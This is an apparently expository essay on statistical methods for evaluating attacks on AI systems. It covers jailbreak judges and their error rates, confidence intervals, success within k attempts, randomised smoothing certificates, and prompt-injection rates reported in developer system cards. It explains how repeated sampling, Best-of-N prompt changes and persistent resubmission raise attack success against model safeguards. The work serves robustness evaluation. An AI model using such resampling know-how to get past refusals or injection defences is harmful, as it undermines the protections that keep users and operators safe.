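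### Measured judge errors

The simplest judges use a keyword list, typically counting an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase such as "I cannot". Nearly half of the 37 papers in Huang and colleagues' survey used such a list, alone or with another judge. This method misses harmful answers that include a disclaimer and counts nonsense as a success if it contains no refusal. In one comparison, a keyword list ranked attacks in almost the opposite order to GuidedBench's own scoring.

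Language models take more of the answer's meaning into account, but their error rates vary widely. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful, and recall, or the true positive rate. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general-purpose models had precisions from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

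The reported ASR equals the true success rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. If 30% of the answers in Gao's test were harmful, the classifier would give an ASR of about 35%, and the general-purpose model with the lowest recall would give about 2%.

Gao recommends correcting the ASR for precision, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* does so by multiplying the ASR by precision. The result equals the true success rate times recall, so it excludes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that were missed. The correction works well for Gao's classifier, giving about 29% in this example. For the model with a recall of 0.06, it gives less than 2%. Precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful, so evaluators cannot simply use the same value for a safer model.

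*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much poorer judging. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four models under five kinds of test, including plain requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, three of the judges were between 51% and 59% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.

People labelled only the answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. These figures therefore show that the judges had great difficulty telling real successes from another judge's false alarms, but they do not measure how often a judge is wrong across a whole evaluation.

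Huang and colleagues found much higher agreement on a random sample of 700 answers. Two experts agreed with each other on 93.4% of the answers, and three language-model judges agreed with the experts on 88.5% to 97.1%. The random sample probably contained many clear cases, and the judges also had a checklist for each question.

Combining judges does not reliably help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with people. ReliableBench keeps only the 41 requests that judges assessed most accurately, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers selected the requests on which the judges had scored well. Leaving out requests that are hard to judge also narrows the range of harms tested.

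A judge's verdict can also depend on the style of an answer. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing the style of answers added up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. A defence that changes how a model writes could therefore appear to make the model safer. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found differences of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models.

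Evaluators therefore need to check the judge on each system and attack they compare. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares six judges on 100 AdvBench prompts and answers, about half of which were successful jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard because it had the lowest false positive rate and its agreement with the labels was competitive. Checking agreement is necessary because a judge that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero.

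About 50 harmless answers are enough to identify a very poor judge but too few to measure a judge's false positive rate precisely. Even if a judge raises no false alarms among 50, its true rate could be up to about 6%, by the rule of three. Detecting the difference between the 16% and 30% false positive rates in the earlier example with 80% power would take about 140 harmless answers from each system.

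### GuidedBench's checklists and intervals

GuidedBench gives the judge a checklist for each question, listing specific things or steps that a useful harmful answer would contain. The checklists average 4.3 points per question. An answer's score is the share of points it contains, and the ASR is the average score over all questions. An answer with one of four points scores 25%, whereas a yes/no judge would have to call it a success or a failure.

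Under this scoring, the best attack averaged about 30% on the core set, although earlier studies had claimed success rates above 90% for some of the tested attacks. Judge errors in those studies do not explain the whole gap, because Huang and colleagues also changed the questions and gave partial credit. An attack that gets half the points on every question scores 50%, even if a yes/no judge would count every answer as a success.

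To check whether 200 questions were enough, they repeatedly drew random samples from their results. At 200 questions, the 95% interval for the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 6.21 points wide, or about ±3.1. They conclude that this is enough to distinguish most attacks, because their ASRs typically differ by more than 10 points.

The simple formula for yes/no results gives a wider interval. At a success rate of 50%, its full width is

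$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 13.9 \text{ points}$$

Most attacks in the study had much lower success rates, which narrows the interval. Applying the formula to the ten attacks' average rates on the core set gives a mean width of about 8 points. Partial credit probably explains most of the remaining difference, because scores between 0 and 1 vary less than yes/no results with the same average.

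Researchers who use 200 prompts with a yes/no judge should therefore not expect intervals of 6 points. If two attacks have true success rates of 45% and 55%, a test that treats their results as independent has about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. A paired test on the same prompts would usually have a better chance. None of these intervals accounts for the judge's systematic errors.

### Looking for examples instead of rates

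Red teaming doesn't always require a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues note that it often serves as an "existence proof", in which testers try to find a harmful behaviour that nobody had anticipated and show that it can happen. One verified harmful answer is enough for this, so testers don't need a representative set of prompts or an estimate of the judge's average error.

The developer can then fix the problem or look for related ones. The number of such discoveries does not show which of two systems is safer, because it also depends on how long the testers searched and how skilled they were.

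Small prompt sets can be useful for a similar reason. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on language models can take hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt, and that larger sets would make this research impractical for some academic groups. A small set is enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all of 50 independent prompts, and people have confirmed the answers, its true success rate on similar prompts is very likely above 94%.

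## Several trials on the same input

Language models usually generate text partly at random, and some image defences add random noise to each image. An attack on such a model may fail on the first try and succeed on the second with the same input. Each input i therefore has its own success probability pᵢ, the share of tries that would succeed in the long run. An evaluation first samples inputs, then samples one or more outputs for each input.

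With n inputs and m tries on each, the average success rate has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,[p_i(1-p_i)]}{nm}}$$

Extra tries on the same input reduce the error from random variation between tries, but not the error from differences between inputs. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on half of the inputs and 90% of the time on the other half. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the measured success rate is 5.0 percentage points with one try per input and 4.1 with ten. Using the same 1,000 tries on 1,000 different inputs would reduce it to 1.6. Several tries per input are still necessary when attackers can also try several times.

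### Randomised image defences

Suppose a randomised defence faces 100 attacked images. It classifies 50 of them correctly in every run, each of another 30 in 90% of runs, and the other 20 in none. Its robust accuracy is 77% if the evaluators average over runs, but 50% if they count only the images classified correctly in every run.

| Measure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | usually 74% to 80% |
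| Average over many runs | 77% |
| Correct in all of 10 runs | 60.5% |
| Correct in all of 100 runs | 50.0% |

The first two rows estimate the same quantity, but averaging makes the estimate more precise. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), for example, reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The last two rows instead measure how many images withstand an attacker who can resubmit them.

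An attacker can submit the same image to a randomised defence repeatedly until the defence misclassifies it. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a defence classifies an image correctly with probability q, it does so N times in a row with probability q^N, which is about 37% for q = 99% and N = 100. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or improve the image between tries.

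A defence can avoid this by using the same random seed for every prediction. Its average accuracy in a single run stays the same, but an identical image always gets the same answer. Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into majority votes. The randomised version lost accuracy as the number of tries grew and fell below the fixed-seed version, even with 100 copies per vote. However, a fixed seed protects only against exact repeats, and an attacker can still submit slightly different images.

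The right measure therefore depends on how many attempts the application allows an attacker. Someone uploading a prohibited picture to a website may be able to try hundreds of times, while someone trying to fool a camera at a border gate may get one chance.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against white-box attacks. One of their three defences, DiffPure, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy images. The original DiffPure kept 88% accuracy under a variant of projected gradient descent. It kept 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns, and it matched the original with three. They conclude that most of the protection comes from the cleaning step. Fixing the seed made little or no difference to the other two defences, although randomised smoothing needed about five copies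 per vote for this to hold.

The 21 points that DiffPure lost are harder to interpret. Randomness may give real protection, because one change to the image has to work with several noise patterns. It may also just disrupt the attack's search, because the gradient points in a different direction at every step. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many random draws before each step of the attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness in these evaluations. The RobustBench leaderboard avoids the problem by excluding classifiers that make random choices.

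### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses noise to prove robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f would choose most often if it saw endless copies of the picture with random noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

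The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from a finite number of copies:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the picture. The most common answer becomes the candidate class.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first 100 would bias the count, because the candidate may have won among them by luck.
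3. It computes a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound p̲ on the candidate's true share of the votes. The error rate α is 0.001, so the bound is too high at most once in 1,000 times.
4. If p̲ is 1/2 or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the candidate class and a certified L2 radius:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹ is 0 at a share of 50% and about 2.3 at 99%. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower bound is 98.9%. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.14.

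The proof considers what an attacker can do to the vote. Moving the picture by an L2 distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The worst possible classifier for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to that movement. For this classifier, the candidate's share falls from p to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big)$$

This stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues prove that no method can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone. An earlier method, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018), gave a smaller radius for the same votes. Li and colleagues used 95% intervals, so they multiplied their accuracies by 0.95 to allow for errors in the bounds.

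### How the number of copies limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the true share is 100%. If all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on the share | Largest radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.46σ |
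| 10,000 | 99.931% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues state that certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 copies, but the formula gives about 218,000. On a graph of certified accuracy against radius, the curve drops abruptly to zero at the largest radius that the number of copies allows. The classifier may well be robust beyond that radius.

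More noise raises the limit on the certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44%, but 12% of the pictures had a certified radius of at least 3. The paper's summary table also lists 19% at a radius of 2 for σ = 0.5, which cannot be right because the limit for σ = 0.5 with 100,000 copies is 1.91. The figure probably belongs to the classifier with σ = 1.0.

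The usual L∞ budget for ImageNet allows an L2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in that table.

The certificate also applies to the ideal classifier g, which votes over infinitely many copies, whereas a system in use votes over a limited number. In one test, a prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions by changing pictures so that the vote is nearly tied. This can work even within the certified radius, so a certificate against wrong answers doesn't guarantee that the system will answer.

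### More copies or more images?

Certificates are slow to compute, so researchers often certify only a few hundred images. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 ImageNet images. At 110 seconds per image, those 500 took about 15 hours, and all 50,000 validation images would have taken 64 days on the same processor. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 500 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from CIFAR-10, with 10,000 copies of each image.

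The 0.001 error rate covers only the votes on one picture, so it can make such results look more precise than they are. With 500 pictures, a certified accuracy of 49% has a 95% margin of ±4.4 points as an estimate for similar pictures, however many copies of each the evaluators classify. With the same amount of computation, they could certify 5,000 pictures using 10,000 copies of each. This would reduce the margin to ±1.4 points but lower the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ. Using more pictures and fewer copies is usually better at small radii.

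Most pictures don't need 100,000 copies if the only question is whether they are robust at one chosen radius. An evaluator who looks at an ordinary interval after every copy and stops at a convenient moment gets too many false certificates, because each look is another chance of error. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, solves this with confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every step simultaneously. One version checks the votes only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on copies and divides the permitted error between the checks:

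$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha}{k(k+1)}, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \alpha_k = \alpha$$

The first check uses half of the permitted error, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the total never exceeds α.

A second version treats each possible vote share as a betting game that would be fair if that share were the true one. The method starts each game with a stake of 1 and bets on each new vote. A fair game has a probability of at most 0.001 of reaching 1,000, so the method rules out any share whose game reaches that total. On CIFAR-10, this version needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether a picture was robust at a radius of 0.5, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. At a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623.

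The saving is much smaller for evaluators who want a precise vote share. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point still took about 200,000 copies on average. Voráček also replaces the Clopper–Pearson bound with a randomised version that is slightly less cautious. This typically raises the limit for a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies only from 3.81σ to about 3.84σ.

Three papers from 2026 try to reduce the computation needed for certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* addresses both the number of copies and the need to train the network on noisy pictures. Without that training, certified accuracy falls sharply. *RRISE* uses a separate estimator to infer the radius. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proposes certificates that take less computation but have a marginal guarantee, which limits the average error rate across inputs. An ordinary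 certificate gives a guarantee for each input, so evaluators who rank the two kinds together should label them.

### Success within k attempts

For language models, the usual question is whether an attacker gets a harmful answer within k attempts. If each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

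$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The rate for a whole prompt set is the average of the rates this formula gives for each prompt. Applying the formula to the average p gives the wrong answer unless p is the same for every prompt. The table compares three sets of 100 prompts with the same one-try rate.

| Success probabilities | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
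| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% on ten prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 100% on one prompt, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The first row shows the highest possible result for a given average, and the last row shows the lowest. Anyone who knows only the one-try rate can therefore say very little about 100 attempts.

Evaluators who sample n answers to a prompt and find c harmful ones can estimate the rate for any k up to n. The standard estimator is the probability that a random choice of k answers from the n includes at least one harmful answer:

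$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With two harmful answers out of 100, this formula gives 19.1% for ten attempts. Putting c/n = 2% into the first formula gives 18.3%, and estimates made that way are slightly too low on average.

False alarms also accumulate over attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time, so people should check the answers that decide a k-try result.

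### Resampling without an attack

Giving one attack more attempts than another can make it look far better. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat by Huang and colleagues (not the team behind GuidedBench). One attack, GCG, adds a suffix to the prompt and improves it over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues sampled one answer with the final suffix, and GCG succeeded on 31% of prompts. Their own attack, Generation Exploitation, kept the prompt's wording and varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. They sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful. This attack succeeded on 89% of prompts.

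A prompt with a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. The comparison therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing GCG with 392 of the 500 suffixes it produces during optimisation.

They then repeated the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 prompts, sampling 49 answers per prompt under each setting. The average success rate for a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how much the model favours its most likely next word). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as sampling became more random.

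This happens because randomness spreads the successes over more prompts. Suppose a model always answers 20 of 100 harmful prompts and always refuses the other 80. The attack success rate is 20% for any number of attempts. If more random settings gave every prompt a 20% chance, the one-try rate would still be 20%, but nearly all the prompts would succeed within 49 attempts. The real change was less extreme, as many prompts became less likely to succeed while others moved from almost no chance to a small one.

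A third test used the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' large comparison of jailbreaks, unaltered, on Llama 2 7B Chat. At a temperature of 2.0, 83% of the prompts produced at least one success in 50 tries. In the original comparison, the best of the 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, also with about 50 tries, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

The 83% is not the share of seriously harmful requests that the model would help with, because many of the 160 prompts were harmless and the judge had 50 chances per prompt to make a mistake. The two studies also used different judges. But the result shows why the baseline needs as many tries as the jailbreak. For a stronger baseline, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes the prompt before each try.

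### Attempts in developers' system cards

AI developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Some cards now give attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email or a webpage.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on it succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the chance of success were 4.7% on every attempt in every case, the last figure would have been about 99%, so some cases must have been much harder to break than others.

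Developers' reporting practices varied in 2026. A comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic's May system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and for 1 and 200 attempts in coding and computer use. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google published no results for prompt injection.

Anthropic had dropped the older benchmark by its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, with results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The table's last column is a new calculation of the 15-attempt rate if every case had the same chance of a successful attack.

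| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts with equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable to one attempt than Opus 5 was to 15. But the conditions differed, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

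The same card shows how little the average per attempt reveals about the number of vulnerable cases. In two further tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each scenario. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no additional safeguards:

| Test | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

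The share of successful attempts was almost the same for coding and computer use, but attacks succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. That scenario accounted for all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts. With so few scenarios, the true share of vulnerable ones could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, adding a filter that looks for hidden instructions lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. With so few successes, chance has a large effect on which scenarios they fall in, so the filter probably did not make any scenario more vulnerable.

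In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. OpenAI added average success rates for its GPT-5.6 models in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. In Anthropic's test with 15 attempts, the order was reversed, with rates of 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The two companies used different attacks, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the difference.

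Allowing more attempts (a larger k) does not necessarily make a test more realistic. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact task an agent is working on, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Safeguards may matter more as attempts accumulate. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, the attack success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% for 200. With safeguards, it was 57.1% for 200.

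### Predicting the rate for larger k

Testing every prompt thousands of times is expensive, so researchers try to predict the result from fewer attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, began with an apparent contradiction. On any single prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially. But averaged over a prompt set, the share of prompts still unbroken often shrinks much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

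$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_k \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the share of unbroken prompts.

The pattern comes from prompts with a very small success probability p. After k attempts, most prompts with p well above 1/k have produced a harmful answer, and those that remain mostly have a smaller p. How quickly the remainder shrinks therefore depends on how many prompts have a p close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the distribution of p follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. Llama 3 8B did not follow the pattern in their data. Attackers broke it on all 159 HarmBench prompts within the permitted attempts, so there were no very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

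Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a forecast. They make n attempts on each prompt, count the successes and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to the prompts' values of p. The fit gives b, and the predicted rate for a larger number of attempts N is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{b}$$

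If 60% of prompts break within 100 attempts, 40% remain unbroken. With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts multiplies that remaining share by 10^−0.3, or about 0.5, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is that 80% of prompts will break. In tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with k, the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text was less successful than the more sophisticated ADV-LLM with one attempt, but more successful with 15. A paper that reports only single-attempt success rates would therefore mislead readers about which attack works better when an attacker can make 15 attempts.

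The forecasts use a Beta distribution, which assumes that every prompt has some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as N grows. If the model would never answer some of the prompts, the forecast will eventually be too high. Evaluators cannot tell from 100 attempts whether such prompts exist. A prompt that resists all 100 could have a p of zero, or it could have a p as high as 3% (by the rule of three) and almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues' method allows a different number of attempts for each prompt, so evaluators can use most of their remaining attempts on the prompts that have not broken yet.
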